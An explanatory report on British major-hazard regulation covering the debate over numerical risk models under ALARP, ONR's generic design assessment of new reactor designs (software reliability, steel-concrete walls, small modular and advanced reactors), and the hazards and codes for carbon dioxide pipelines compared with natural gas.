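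Miller's legal argument is less convincing. After several miscarriages of justice involving statistics, the Royal Statistical Society published guides for judges, lawyers and expert witnesses. Miller concludes from them that complex risk models are inadmissible in court. But the guides are advice from a learned society, and judges decide what evidence to admit. Miller also notes that no court has tested the probabilistic part of a safety case for a major-hazard site. The 1949 judgment, as HSE quotes it, requires a "computation" that weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice. Miller may be right that this computation need not be arithmetic, but the wording does not rule arithmetic out.

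Miller proposes a "Well-Reasoned Argument" in place of prediction. In it, the dutyholder shows that it has identified the foreseeable hazards, understood their consequences, and removed or minimised their sources. It also shows that its barriers are effective and independent, and that it has followed good practice where any exists. It must adopt every other control unless it can show, from logic or society's expectations, that the cost is greatly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

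How much analysis is needed depends on the hazard. Standards are enough for common hazards, and a single measure may deal with a group of others. For example, pipework can be made strong enough to withstand any pressure that could arise. If that is too expensive, the analyst has to trace each sequence of events that could raise the pressure too far.

Miller applies this to the explosion that killed two people at Esso's Longford plant in Australia, where operating errors let metal become brittle and fracture. A tougher metal would have removed the danger. He argues that to justify relying on procedures instead, the company would have had to trace the mistakes its operators could make and provide enough independent barriers against them. An average rate of human error would have given no information about the decisions at that plant.

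The method can also justify refusing expensive measures. Offshore operators had considered it good practice to shut down a gas platform if its fire-fighting system failed. Miller found that the system could not stop a fire from spreading and would produce large amounts of superheated steam. Maintaining it also exposed technicians to helicopter flights and the other dangers of the platform. He successfully argued against the shutdowns without estimating how often a fire would occur.

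Miller also reviewed 13 well-known accidents and judged that numerical prediction would have been no help in three and a disadvantage in the other ten. This is weak evidence, because he sometimes had to guess what analysis the companies had done, and a sample of only accidents leaves out any that a risk model prevented.

### The case for keeping numbers

A reasoned argument may contain unstated probabilities. Miller would let a chemical company treat an explosion as unforeseeable if it could happen only when a large, well-protected pipe ruptured, the wind was unfavourable and the shutdown system failed, all at once. This is a judgement that the combination is extremely unlikely. If the company gave a probability for each event, an inspector could dispute each figure separately.

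Miller's method is also hard to apply to measures that are neither obviously worthwhile nor obviously absurd. He says any reasonable person would see that burying a nuclear power station deep underground is grossly disproportionate. But a dutyholder must adopt any measure that it cannot show to be grossly disproportionate, so the company would probably have to build its £1 million wall. If 100 companies built similar walls and the central estimate was correct, they would together spend £100 million to prevent an average of 1.8 deaths. Partly for this reason, the UK government's appraisal guidance, *Managing risks to the public*, recommends wider use of monetary values. It aims to make decisions more consistent, with more effort in some areas and less where the benefits do not justify the costs.

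Risk models can be useful even when their final figure is unreliable. HSE values them for showing how the parts of a plant depend on one another and which parts contribute most to the risk. ONR expects complex, high-hazard facilities to use probabilistic analysis alongside the more cautious method of assuming particular faults and checking that the plant can withstand them. Miller reports that in studying gas explosions, he learned more from detailed simulations of a few scenarios than from a probabilistic model, at about the same cost. His experience is a good reason to simulate explosions when engineers understand the physics, but probabilities may still help them choose which scenarios to simulate.

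Miller also objects on mathematical grounds that analysts should average over all possible frequencies instead of using a single estimate, and that once the error exceeds a factor of ten, this average makes every proposed measure mandatory. He is right about the averaging, and it changes the result in the invented example. Suppose the company is 90 per cent sure that the true frequency lies within a factor of ten of its estimate, and that its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. High frequencies then pull the average up to about 2.7 ruptures in 100,000 years. The ceiling rises from £407,520 to about £1.09 million, which is just enough to require the wall, but the company could still refuse a wall that cost £2 million. Greater uncertainty of this kind raises the limit on what a dutyholder must spend but does not remove it.

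The calculation is most useful for finding the rupture frequency at which the decision would change. The company needs to know only whether its tank is likely to rupture more often than about once in 41,000 years, so it can direct its tests at the welds, corrosion and operating errors most likely to settle that question. If the tests leave it open, the company cannot rely on its central estimate to justify not building the wall, whether the inspector follows HSE's guidance or Miller's argument.

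## New reactor designs: judging safety in stages before construction

Nobody can observe how safely a new kind of reactor runs until one is built, and by then a basic design fault would be very expensive to correct. British regulators therefore offer to examine a design before construction starts, separately from any application to build it on a particular site. This procedure, generic design assessment (GDA), becomes more detailed at each step, so the developer can begin by stating its intentions and supply much of the evidence later. HSE, whose nuclear inspectors have since moved to ONR, began the first assessments with the Environment Agency in 2007.

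### The three steps

According to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), the applicant, called the requesting party, is normally the company that sells the reactor or a consortium that includes that company. The requesting party applies to the government, and a minister then asks ONR and the Environment Agency to assess the design. The requesting party pays ONR's costs. GDA is voluntary, so a company may apply for a site licence with a design that has not been through it. ONR still expects most developers to use GDA because it reduces the risk of a late and costly surprise.

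ONR will not assess a new safety system on its own, because inspectors cannot judge the system without knowing the plant it protects. A developer whose only innovation is a control system therefore has to submit the reactor as well. ONR also wants the design to be mature enough that its inspectors do not end up helping to design it. A complete but early concept can go through only the first two steps.

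Step 1 takes about 12 months. The requesting party describes the design and its distinguishing features, lists the codes it has used and any departures from them, and identifies the parts that still need development. It also explains how it intends to show that risks are ALARP. Since there may be no site yet, it defines a "generic site envelope", a set of assumed site characteristics for the safety analysis. It then compares its documents with British expectations and proposes a way to fill each gap. ONR expects the ALARP demonstration to be one of the largest gaps for a foreign design.

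In Step 2, which takes another 12 months, ONR looks for fundamental problems that could rule the design out. The requesting party must show that the design is *likely* to reduce risks to ALARP. It must also show that its methods and codes are consistent with relevant good practice, and explain every deviation. It freezes the design at an agreed date so that its safety case and ONR's assessment cover the same reactor.

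In Step 3, which takes about 24 months, ONR examines the evidence in detail. The requesting party submits any outstanding research results at the start. Inspectors cannot read everything, so they sample the evidence, mainly in areas where a weakness would be most serious. They may also commission their own calculations or research. A full assessment covers 22 technical topics, from chemistry to decommissioning. Security is one of them, but ONR does not apply the ALARP framework to it, because an intelligent attacker plans ahead and nobody can estimate the risk numerically as they might for an equipment failure.

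The sequence follows ONR's general approach to safety cases. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), ONR tells inspectors to expect an early case to consist mostly of intentions, claims and principles, and the case for an operating plant to contain far more evidence and analysis. An early case must still give confidence that the later ones will succeed. Between GDA steps, ONR reviews whether the requesting party is ready to continue, and it can hold the process back if the work so far is inadequate, so that a developer can't keep promising evidence it will never have.

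### Questions, issues and acceptance

Inspectors raise questions at three levels. A regulatory query is a request for information and does not imply that anything is wrong. A regulatory observation identifies a possible shortfall, and the requesting party has to do new work to resolve it. A regulatory issue concerns a shortfall serious enough to prevent acceptance. ONR publishes the observations and issues, with the requesting party's plans for resolving them. The public can comment on the design through a website run by the requesting party.

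If ONR is satisfied at the end of Step 3, it issues a design acceptance confirmation, which means it is confident that a company could build and operate the reactor safely and securely on a site within the generic envelope. If significant problems remain but look solvable, ONR may issue an interim confirmation with a list of "GDA issues", which must be resolved before it will consider allowing safety-related construction to begin. If the shortfall is unacceptable, ONR issues no confirmation. If the assessment stops after Step 2, ONR issues only a statement of its findings so far.

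A confirmation lasts ten years. To renew it, the requesting party must review the safety case as the operator of an existing plant would, and may have to add improvements that have since become reasonably practicable.

None of these documents is a licence or legally binding. The future operator still needs a nuclear site licence, a safety case for its own site, and ONR's specific permission to start safety-related construction. It also takes over legal responsibility for safety. ONR therefore wants the requesting party to write the generic case for a future operator to use, not merely to satisfy the regulator.

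The operator also inherits a list of "assessment findings", which are matters on which the generic case is sufficient but more evidence will be needed later. That evidence may depend, for instance, on the site, the operator's choices, the manufacturer's detailed design or commissioning tests. The difference between a finding and a GDA issue limits what a developer can postpone. The developer could wait until the supplier has designed a particular pump before showing how it performs, but could not postpone resolving a serious doubt about whether the cooling method works at all, because that doubt would make the generic case insufficient.

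### The designs assessed so far

Four designs entered GDA in 2007, but their developers withdrew two of them before the end. Two more designs have since completed it.

| Design | Type | Requesting party | Started | Completed | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | Pressurised water | EDF and AREVA | 2007 | 2012 | 5 years |
| AP1000 | Pressurised water | Westinghouse | 2007 | 2017 | 10 years, including a pause of several years |
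| UK ABWR | Boiling water | Hitachi-GE | 2013 | 2017 | 4 years |
| UK HPR1000 | Pressurised water | CGN, EDF and GNI | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |

Three small modular reactors, which are also water-cooled but smaller than existing power reactors, are following them. According to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026), the Rolls-Royce SMR entered GDA in 2022 and was in Step 3 in June 2026. Holtec's SMR-300, which entered in December 2023, was in Step 2. GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 entered in January 2024 and completed Step 2 in December 2025, so it had passed the check for fundamental problems but did not have a design acceptance confirmation. The regulators also want to work faster, and World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes the changes they have proposed to ministers.

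The first two acceptances are a practical answer to the engineers who argue that a new design can't get permission without operating experience, which it can't gain until it has permission. ONR accepted the EPR in 2012 and the AP1000 in 2017, before any reactor of either design was running. The first of each started up in China in 2018. ONR relied on analysis, tests and experience with other water-cooled reactors, but some features of each design had no adequate precedent, including the EPR's computers and the AP1000's walls.

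### Judging software without a physical failure rate

Engineers can estimate when a steel pipe will break by measuring the strength of the steel and the forces on it. They can also count how often valves and relays of a given type fail. Software fails when its inputs trigger a mistake in its specification or code, rather than through wear, and it may fail in the same way whenever those inputs recur. Running the same program on four computers gives limited protection, because all four may receive the same inputs.

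ONR therefore applies its limits on reliability claims for complex systems to software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), also known by its reference number NS-TAST-GD-046, sets the limit for any single computer-based safety system at one failure in 10,000 demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, for example by shutting the reactor down. The dutyholder normally needs to support the figure with 95 to 99 per cent confidence. Less important systems face stricter limits:

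| Class of system | Claim that ONR would initially accept | Limit if the evidence is strong enough |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, the most important to safety | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| Class 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Class 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

A dutyholder without a robust justification for its software should claim no better than about three failures in ten demands, which makes the system almost useless in a safety case. The limit of one in 10,000 is a judgement about how much anyone can demonstrate with current techniques, and the software may be far more reliable. ONR bases the figure on several sources, including the report of an HSE study group, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (1998), and a common position of several countries' nuclear regulators. ONR would consider a claim of higher reliability if advances in software engineering made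 one possible.

A dutyholder needs two separate kinds of evidence to reach even the permitted figure. For the first, which ONR calls "production excellence", the developer must have used suitable standards and quality controls at every stage, from specification to finished system, and tested every function. People who did not write the specification or design the software must check the result. For a reactor's most important safety systems, the tests should run every line of code and every branch, and the complete system may have to run on site for a year before any radioactive material enters the plant.

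The other kind consists of "independent confidence-building measures". A team with no ties to the supplier examines the final product, preferably using tools and methods the supplier didn't use. It may analyse the source code without running it, looking for inconsistencies and dangerous constructions. For the most important systems, somebody must also translate the machine code back into a form that people can compare with the specification, to check for errors introduced by the software tools.

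ONR wants both careful development and independent checks because each partly covers the other's weakness. A careful developer can still make mistakes, and an inspection can miss them. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, they cast doubt on the whole production process. The dutyholder must then correct the faults, re-examine the process for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks. If the production process had known weaknesses, the dutyholder must compensate with extra work aimed at them, and this work does not count as independent checking.

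### What statistical testing can prove

ONR also recommends statistical testing, in which engineers simulate a large number of demands and count the failures. Suppose that a system fails on a proportion *p* of demands. The chance that it will pass *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the failure rate is no worse than *p*, the tester needs enough tests to satisfy:

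**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C**

For one failure in 10,000 demands and 99 per cent confidence, *n* is about 46,000, the figure ONR gives. For 50 per cent confidence, which may be adequate for a best estimate in a risk model, about 7,000 tests are enough.

The number of tests rises in proportion to the reliability claimed. If each test took ten minutes on one machine, 46,000 tests would take about 320 days. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in ten million demands would take 46 million tests and about 875 years. More machines would shorten the work, but after any failure the developer would have to correct the software and test the new version.

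The calculation also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Testers must choose the demands at random, in the proportions the plant would produce. Every test must start with the system in the same state, and no test may influence another. Testers also need a reliable way to decide whether each response was correct. If they misjudge the conditions of a real accident, 46,000 successes may be weak evidence of how the software would behave in one. ONR therefore bases its judgement mainly on how the developer made and checked the software, and uses test statistics as support.

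### The EPR's control and protection systems

A nuclear power station has a control system to keep the reactor running normally and a protection system to shut it down and cool it when something goes wrong. The protection system must work even when the control system fails, so the two have to be independent. Otherwise, a single fault could both start an accident and disable the defence against it.

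EDF and AREVA used computers for both the control and protection systems in the EPR. HSE's nuclear inspectors objected to this design in 2009, and that November they issued a joint statement with the nuclear regulators of France and Finland, where EPRs were already under construction. The regulators considered the two systems too closely interconnected to satisfy the principle of independence. Their concern was with the architecture, because each complex connection was another route by which a problem in one system might affect the other. They had not found a programming error that would cause an accident.

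British inspectors had already faced a similar problem at Sizewell B, which began operating in 1995. As ONR explains, the station's protection had to fail no more than about once in ten million demands. The designers could justify a failure rate of about one in 1,000 for the primary protection system and one in 10,000 for the secondary one. Multiplying these gives one in ten million, but the result is valid only if the systems fail independently. If a shared fault disabled both once in 100,000 demands, the combination would be at least a hundred times less reliable than calculated. The Sizewell argument relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, which was unlikely to share a fault with the computer-based primary system.

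ONR says that, despite significant research, there is still no agreed way to show that two complex computer systems will not tend to fail on the same demands. Before the dispute over the EPR, the 2008 edition of its guidance *Computer Based Safety Systems* already had an appendix on using two different computer-based systems together.

EDF and AREVA agreed to restrict communication between the protection system and less important systems, and to add a non-computerised safety system to the British EPR that uses hard-wired electronics to shut down and cool the reactor if the computers fail. In March 2011, the companies also added a section to the safety report on how they would justify their software, according to a later edition of the report (EDF Energy, 2012). The section covered production excellence, independent confidence-building measures and statistical testing. ONR gave the EPR interim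 acceptance in December 2011, while design information for the backup was still among the outstanding GDA issues. It gave full acceptance a year later.

The backup made the safety case depend less on the software's failure rate, which was still just as hard to measure. The developers could estimate the reliability of the hard-wired equipment from the failure rates of its parts, and could claim a modest reliability for the computers. This was possible because the most urgent actions in a reactor accident are simple enough for equipment without software to perform. Such a backup would be much less useful for a safety function so complicated that only a computer could perform it.

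When a plant needs different systems for its most important safety functions, ONR now expects at least one of those systems to be non-computerised. It makes a narrow exception for two different computer systems if the dutyholder follows the procedure for equipment without reliability data and obtains an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail together.

### The AP1000's steel and concrete walls

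The AP1000 raised a problem that engineers could study with destructive tests. Westinghouse planned to make many of the plant's walls and floors from factory-built modules, each with two steel plates joined by steel connectors. Workers would set each module in place and fill it with concrete. The plates would hold the wet concrete and then reinforce it in place of the usual steel bars. Westinghouse used the same principle for much of the shield building, which surrounds the reactor's containment vessel, protects it against storms and aircraft, and supports a large tank of cooling water on its roof.

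Designers had nuclear codes for steel structures and for reinforced concrete, but American codes did not yet cover this combination of the two. In October 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Westinghouse that it had not shown that parts of the shield building could withstand their design loads. Westinghouse revised the building, and researchers at Purdue University loaded large samples of the wall until they failed.

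The researchers needed to know how the wall would fail as well as how strong it was. A ductile wall bends before it breaks and can pass some of its load to the surrounding structure, while a brittle wall gives way suddenly. In the tests, samples representing the less heavily reinforced parts of the building failed in a brittle way. John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, formally objected to the design for this reason. Other NRC staff replied that the forces in those parts would be well below the strength the samples had shown. The NRC approved the design in December 2011.

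In the same month as the American approval, ONR gave the AP1000 interim acceptance with 51 GDA issues to resolve, including the justification of the steel-concrete modules and the shield building. Westinghouse then suspended the assessment for several years. After it returned and supplied further justification, ONR closed all 51 issues and gave full acceptance in March 2017. In 2015, the American Institute of Steel Construction had published design rules for steel-concrete walls in nuclear plants, so good practice for the modules began to appear while ONR's assessment was still open.

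Ma disagreed with his colleagues about how much margin makes up for an undesirable kind of failure, and test results alone could not settle the question. But the tests did narrow the argument to a few identifiable parts of one building, because concrete and steel behave fairly smoothly as loads change. A wall that survives a large force will normally survive a smaller one of the same kind. Software, however, can respond correctly to one set of inputs and fail on a slightly different set, so 46,000 successful software tests support a weaker conclusion than tests that broke a few dozen walls.

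### Testing at reduced scale

Some new reactors rely on passive cooling, in which water circulates because hot water is less dense than cold, without pumps. The pressure that drives the flow is approximately:

**Driving pressure = density difference × gravity × height**

This pressure is small compared with what a pump can supply, so errors in estimating friction matter more. In a test rig one-third as tall as the plant, the same density difference produces only a third of the driving pressure, but steam bubbles stay about the same size. Engineers therefore use the rig to check a computer model, then use the model to predict how the full-sized plant will behave, rather than multiplying the rig's results by three.

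Holtec is preparing such tests for the SMR-300 at Idaho National Laboratory, using a one-third-scale model of the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec's SMR-300 test facility taking shape at INL* (2026). Holtec plans to examine the design's margins in steady operation and during sudden changes, and says the results could also support later increases in power. Increasing the power would probably reduce the margin, so a regulator would have to know the power level at which the safety case claims that margin.

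Rolls-Royce SMR's plant will stand on aseismic bearings, a novel feature that reduces the shaking that reaches the structure during an earthquake. World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reports that the construction company Skanska completed a demonstration bearing pedestal in November 2026, ten months after winning the contract. A demonstrator can show that builders can make the pedestal as designed. To show that the bearings would protect the reactor, Rolls-Royce SMR also needs evidence of how they move under earthquake loads and how they age.

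### How much good practice was missing

All four designs that have completed GDA cool the reactor with water, as do the three small reactors. Engineers have decades of experience with the fuel, the pressure vessels and the ways such plants lose their cooling. The ABWR had been operating in Japan since 1996. ONR can therefore compare most of a water-cooled design with relevant good practice, as it does for any familiar plant.

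This precedent also constrains the new parts. A developer cannot justify departing from good practice with numbers alone, but according to ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), a cost-benefit argument is easier to accept if engineering analysis also shows that the departure is clearly safer. A developer that replaces pumps with passive cooling can therefore compare the two arrangements in the same accidents, instead of having to argue for passive cooling in isolation.

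GDA is only partly a case of missing good practice, because much of the work is showing that a foreign design meets British expectations or that another country's codes offer equivalent safety. The AP1000's walls and the EPR's software did involve gaps of the kinds described earlier. For the walls, there were two codes, but each covered only one of the materials. The software had standards, but following them could not establish the very low failure rate that the safety case needed.

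The two cases are still useful evidence because the regulators identified what precedent did not cover and demanded more work on it, rather than letting the familiar parts of the plant make up for weak evidence about the new ones. But the familiar parts made this work much easier. Inspectors knew what the walls and the protection system had to do, and for the EPR they could ask for an older technology as a backup. The cases show that GDA can deal with a few new features in a mostly familiar plant, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would deal with a plant in which the coolant, the fuel and the likely accidents are all unfamiliar.

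### Gas-cooled, sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors

ONR uses the term "advanced modular reactor" for designs with novel coolants or fuels. It assesses them in the same three steps as water-cooled reactors and requires the same justified codes and supporting research. ONR is more likely to want its own research if Britain has little knowledge of the technology.

These requirements affect each technology differently. A gas-cooled reactor with coated fuel relies heavily on the coatings to retain radioactive material, so its developer needs evidence of how consistently the factory makes them and how they behave at very high temperatures. Liquid sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, so sodium-cooled reactors could have accidents that codes for water-cooled plants do not consider. Some molten-salt designs dissolve the fuel in the coolant, so limits on the temperature or swelling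 of fuel rods do not apply to them. None of the three technologies has yet completed a British GDA.

The American company TerraPower began Step 1 in June 2026 with Natrium, a sodium-cooled fast reactor. World Nuclear News reports that ONR's first tasks were to become familiar with the reactor and agree with the company on the scope and plan of the assessment. Britain operated a sodium-cooled prototype reactor at Dounreay in Scotland from 1974 to 1994. Its operating record helps to identify hazards, but it comes from a different design and an earlier period of regulation.

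X-energy's Xe-100 is a helium-cooled reactor whose small, protectively coated fuel particles can withstand very high temperatures without melting. The government asked the regulators to assess it in September 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026), X-energy was already taking part in a preliminary review of selected topics, and GDA would start once the parties had agreed on timescales and resources. The assessment should take about three years. Without waiting for the result, the government backed plans for up to 12 of the reactors at Hartlepool in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Next generation nuclear project endorsed* (2026), published on 3 December, but this endorsement does not replace ONR's judgement on safety.

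X-energy hopes to reuse material that the NRC has already reviewed. In October 2026, the NRC's staff finished evaluating an application to build four Xe-100 reactors in Texas. Their *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the application meets the applicable standards and generally follows American guidance for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, with some acceptable variations. An independent advisory committee reviewed the novel topics separately. Some good practice for the Xe-100 therefore exists before the British assessment has begun.

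ONR can use such a review to save time, but it must reach its own decision. It will consider whether the American assessment covered the same version of the design, how much of the underlying evidence it can see, and whether X-energy can also show that risks are ALARP. The NRC's staff reviewed a preliminary design for a construction permit and found reasonable assurance that the final design would meet the NRC's requirements. ONR will need more detailed evidence before it can issue a design acceptance confirmation.

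## Carbon dioxide pipelines: borrowing the rules of a similar hazard

Carbon capture and storage collects carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and injects it into rock deep underground, which in Britain means under the sea. Most of the gas will probably travel by pipeline. A carbon dioxide pipeline looks much like a natural gas pipeline, for which British engineers have detailed codes, but it behaves differently when it breaks. HSE and the industry dealt with this by using natural gas as a reference hazard, a well-understood hazard whose rules or data people borrow for a new one.

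### How high-pressure carbon dioxide causes harm

Capture projects would handle far more carbon dioxide than existing industries. A power station that burns 8,000 tonnes of coal a day produces up to 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Harper's *Assessment of the major hazard potential of carbon dioxide (CO2)*, published by HSE in 2011. One pipeline could hold 10,000 tonnes, although valves would divide it into sections. By comparison, a fire-extinguishing system in Mönchengladbach, Germany, accidentally released about 15 tonnes in 2008. The gas leaked from the building into still air and poisoned 107 people, 19 of whom went to hospital. In 1986, Lake Nyos in Cameroon released an estimated 1.6 million tonnes of volcanic carbon dioxide, which killed about 1,700 people.

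Operators prefer to move carbon dioxide in its "dense phase", either as a liquid or, above 31°C and 74 bar, as a supercritical fluid with the density of a liquid and the viscosity of a gas. If the pipe breaks, the fluid expands and cools so sharply that some of it freezes into dry ice at about −78°C. The cold can make nearby steel brittle, and dry ice on the ground may turn back into gas and keep feeding the cloud. Even before this cooling, carbon dioxide is about one and a half times as dense as air, so it can flow downhill. HSE's *General hazards of Carbon Dioxide* warns that it can collect in trenches and depressions. Natural gas is mostly methane, which is lighter than air and tends to rise.

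Air containing 15 per cent carbon dioxide threatens life at once, because the inhaled gas makes the blood more acidic and disrupts breathing, the heart and the nervous system. Many people think of carbon dioxide as a gas that suffocates by displacing oxygen, but Harper calculates that it would have to make up about 50 per cent of the air to lower the oxygen to an immediately dangerous level. *A comparison of hazard and risks for carbon dioxide and natural gas* (Wilday, McGillivray and colleagues, 2009) reports that people may lose consciousness within a few minutes at 7 per cent, and lists the lack of any significant initial sensory warning among the hazards of the pure gas.

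A break can also spread along the pipe. When a high-pressure pipe splits, a wave of falling pressure travels away from the break and the crack follows it. If the wave is faster than the crack, the pressure at the crack's tip drops and the crack stops. In dense-phase carbon dioxide, the pressure falls quickly until the liquid begins to boil, then stays near that level while it boils, keeping the tip under load for longer. Impurities such as nitrogen, hydrogen, oxygen and argon change the pressure at which boiling starts. HSE's *Guidance on conveying carbon dioxide in pipelines* therefore tells designers to make the steel thick and tough enough to stop such a fracture quickly.

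Impurities can damage a pipeline during normal operation. Carbon dioxide reacts with water to form carbonic acid, which corrodes carbon steel, and HSE warns that other impurities may be a greater corrosion hazard than the acid. Some impurities also damage the rubber-like seals in valves. If several factories share a pipeline, each may supply a different mixture, so the designer has to consider the composition in every section.

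### Calculating a dangerous dose

HSE combines the concentration of a poisonous gas and the length of exposure into a single number, the toxic load. HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity* gives the general formula:

**Toxic load = cⁿ × t**

Here *c* is the concentration in parts per million, *t* is the time in minutes, and *n* depends on the substance. The "dangerous toxic load" is the load that would severely distress almost everyone exposed, seriously injure some, and kill about 1 per cent. For carbon dioxide, *n* is 8 and the dangerous toxic load is 1.5 × 10⁴⁰. A load ten times as large would kill about half the people exposed.

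For an exposure of ten minutes, *c*⁸ must equal 1.5 × 10³⁹. This gives a concentration of about 79,000 parts per million, or 7.9 per cent of the air. Harper tabulates the results for other exposures:

| Length of exposure | Concentration that gives the dangerous toxic load | Concentration that would kill about half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10.5% | 14% |
| 10 minutes | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| 30 minutes | 6.9% | 9.2% |
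| 60 minutes | 6.3% | 8.4% |

A power of 8 is unusually high. Doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide multiplies the toxic load by 2⁸, or 256, compared with four for chlorine, where *n* is 2. At 15.8 per cent, a person would receive the dangerous toxic load in just over two seconds, instead of the ten minutes it takes at half that concentration. Two seconds is shorter than a normal breath, so nobody should take the figure literally, but a person who walks a short way into a cloud may go from discomfort to danger of death with little time to turn back.

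The formula also magnifies errors in concentration. If a model puts the concentration 20 per cent too low, the calculated load is about six times too low. An error in the length of exposure matters much less, so Wilday and colleagues considered modelling whether people would escape to be of secondary importance.

The constants are uncertain. *CCSA Heath and Safety Working Group Meeting*, a presentation by an HSE policy adviser (Jeffrey, 2025), reports that HSE usually derives them from experiments on animals, but some animals can withstand concentrations above 30 per cent. It also summarises a specialist meeting that considered whether high and low concentrations need separate models. There are too few data to develop such models, and further exposure experiments on animals or people would bring little or no benefit. Several European countries use HSE's figures, and neither Britain nor the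 Netherlands plans to revise them. A pipeline operator therefore has to allow for the uncertainty in other ways, for example by keeping the pipe further from houses.

### Natural gas as the reference hazard

Natural gas was an obvious choice of reference hazard because Britain had long moved it across the country through similar steel pipes and already regulated it as dangerous. Under the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996, every pipeline operator has general duties on design, operation and maintenance. Operators of pipelines that carry a listed "dangerous fluid" have extra duties because an accident could harm many people. Natural gas is on the list when its pressure exceeds 7 bar above atmospheric pressure, but carbon dioxide was not listed at any pressure.

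HSE commissioned a study, RR749, *Comparison of risks from carbon dioxide and natural gas pipelines*, to help decide whether it should be. The aim was to find out whether the same level of risk would extend less far, as far or further from a carbon dioxide pipeline than from a natural gas pipeline. Wilday and colleagues published the method and results as a conference paper. They based the comparison on a real gas pipeline 18 kilometres long, with an outside diameter of 762 millimetres and walls 12.7 millimetres thick, and changed only the fluid inside it.

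They first considered a complete rupture. For natural gas, they calculated how far away a fireball and jet of flame would expose people to a dangerous dose of heat. For carbon dioxide, they calculated how far downwind people would receive a dangerous toxic load. The natural gas distance was 138 metres at 7 bar and 306 metres at 32 bar. The carbon dioxide distance was between 126 and 160 metres in calm, stable air, at pressures between 7 and 32 bar. Natural gas was worse at equal pressure, but the relevant comparison was with natural gas at 7 bar, because lawmakers had already judged that dangerous enough to need the extra duties.

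The researchers then added smaller leaks and the frequency of each kind of failure, and worked out the yearly chance that a person at a given distance would receive a dangerous dose.

| Pressure | Yearly chance of a dangerous dose | Distance for carbon dioxide | Distance for natural gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bar | 1 in a million | 12 m | Not reached |
| 32 bar | 0.3 in a million | 67 m | 100 m |
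| 15 bar | 0.3 in a million | 55 m | Not reached |

Carbon dioxide posed a greater risk than natural gas close to the pipe and a smaller risk further away. Wilday and colleagues judged the two risks roughly comparable and concluded that carbon dioxide was toxic enough to count as a dangerous fluid.

Part of this similarity came from the assumed failure rates. The study assumed that a carbon dioxide pipeline at 32 bar would rupture about 12 times as often as the same pipe carrying natural gas, which raised the calculated risk from ruptures by the same factor. A review for HSE had found few relevant data and suggested that, as a precaution, analysts could use failure rates for hazardous-liquid pipelines. The study also assumed that natural gas would ignite in fewer than half of releases, whereas carbon dioxide can do harm without ignition.

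Another simplification made carbon dioxide look safer. The researchers studied only vapour, at pressures up to 32 bar, because the available software could not model dry ice forming. Capture projects were likely to use dense-phase carbon dioxide at much higher pressures, for which Wilday and colleagues expected hazard ranges to be "substantially larger".

The comparison was good evidence on whether carbon dioxide should have the same legal status as natural gas. If even the low-pressure vapour was about as dangerous as a fluid already on the list, the dense phase very probably belonged on the list too. But the comparison was poor evidence on how far a dense-phase pipeline should be from a school, which depends on the distances the study could not calculate.

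HSE's later guidance did not separate these two questions. It cites RR749 for the conclusion that a release from a dense-phase carbon dioxide pipeline presents a similar level of risk to one from a high-pressure natural gas pipeline. It then advises designers to consider a hazard category similar to the one their chosen code gives high-pressure natural gas. This was stricter than the category the codes gave carbon dioxide at the time, but the published calculations do not show that it was strict enough for dense-phase carbon dioxide.

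### Codes written for a different fluid

Good practice for carbon dioxide pipelines has a familiar gap, because the existing standards cover a different substance. In 2008, HSE's *Pipeline design codes and standards for use in UK CO2 Storage* listed four codes: the British PD 8010, the European BS EN 14161, the Institute of Petroleum's IP6, and DNV OS-F101 for subsea pipelines. All four applied to carbon dioxide in principle, but three classed it as a non-flammable, non-toxic gas and none dealt with the dense phase. HSE explained that the drafters left this out because nobody they were writing for had yet needed to move carbon dioxide that way.

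The United States did have long experience, because oil companies there pump carbon dioxide into old fields to force out more oil. But the federal pipeline rules covered carbon dioxide only as a supercritical fluid. One of the two associated engineering standards excluded it, and the other did not list it among its intended fluids. HSE concluded that adopting the American codes might bring limited technical benefit. American carbon dioxide pipelines also provided less reliability data than oil and gas pipelines did.

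The British codes were still useful for much of the work, such as choosing the strength of the steel, laying the pipe and inspecting it. They were least reliable on how far the pipe should be from buildings. The 2004 edition of PD 8010 used the pipe's size and pressure to calculate a minimum distance, then multiplied it by a "substance factor" for the danger of the fluid. It put carbon dioxide in Category C, with harmless gases, and had no factor for its dense phase.

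HSE therefore told operators that, "until detailed standards become available", they should support their ALARP case with sound engineering and experimental evidence, especially if their risk models were unvalidated or only partly validated. They should use models of the escaping fluid that had been tested against experiments with carbon dioxide. If a pipeline passed through a populated area, a detailed computer simulation of the gas flow might be justified. Specialist guidance also began to appear, including a recommended practice for carbon dioxide pipelines from the engineering company DNV in 2010.

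### What large-scale tests added

Operators could not easily follow the advice to use tested models. Harper reported in 2011 that few models could handle dense-phase carbon dioxide and that he believed none had been validated for it. For the sudden failure of a tank holding 200 tonnes, a widely used commercial program predicted that people up to 46 metres away would receive the dangerous toxic load. When HSE used the same program only for the initial cloud and its own preferred model for the spread, the distance was 179 metres. The commercial program's developers had checked it against experiments, but the data were confidential, so HSE could not judge how well it had performed.

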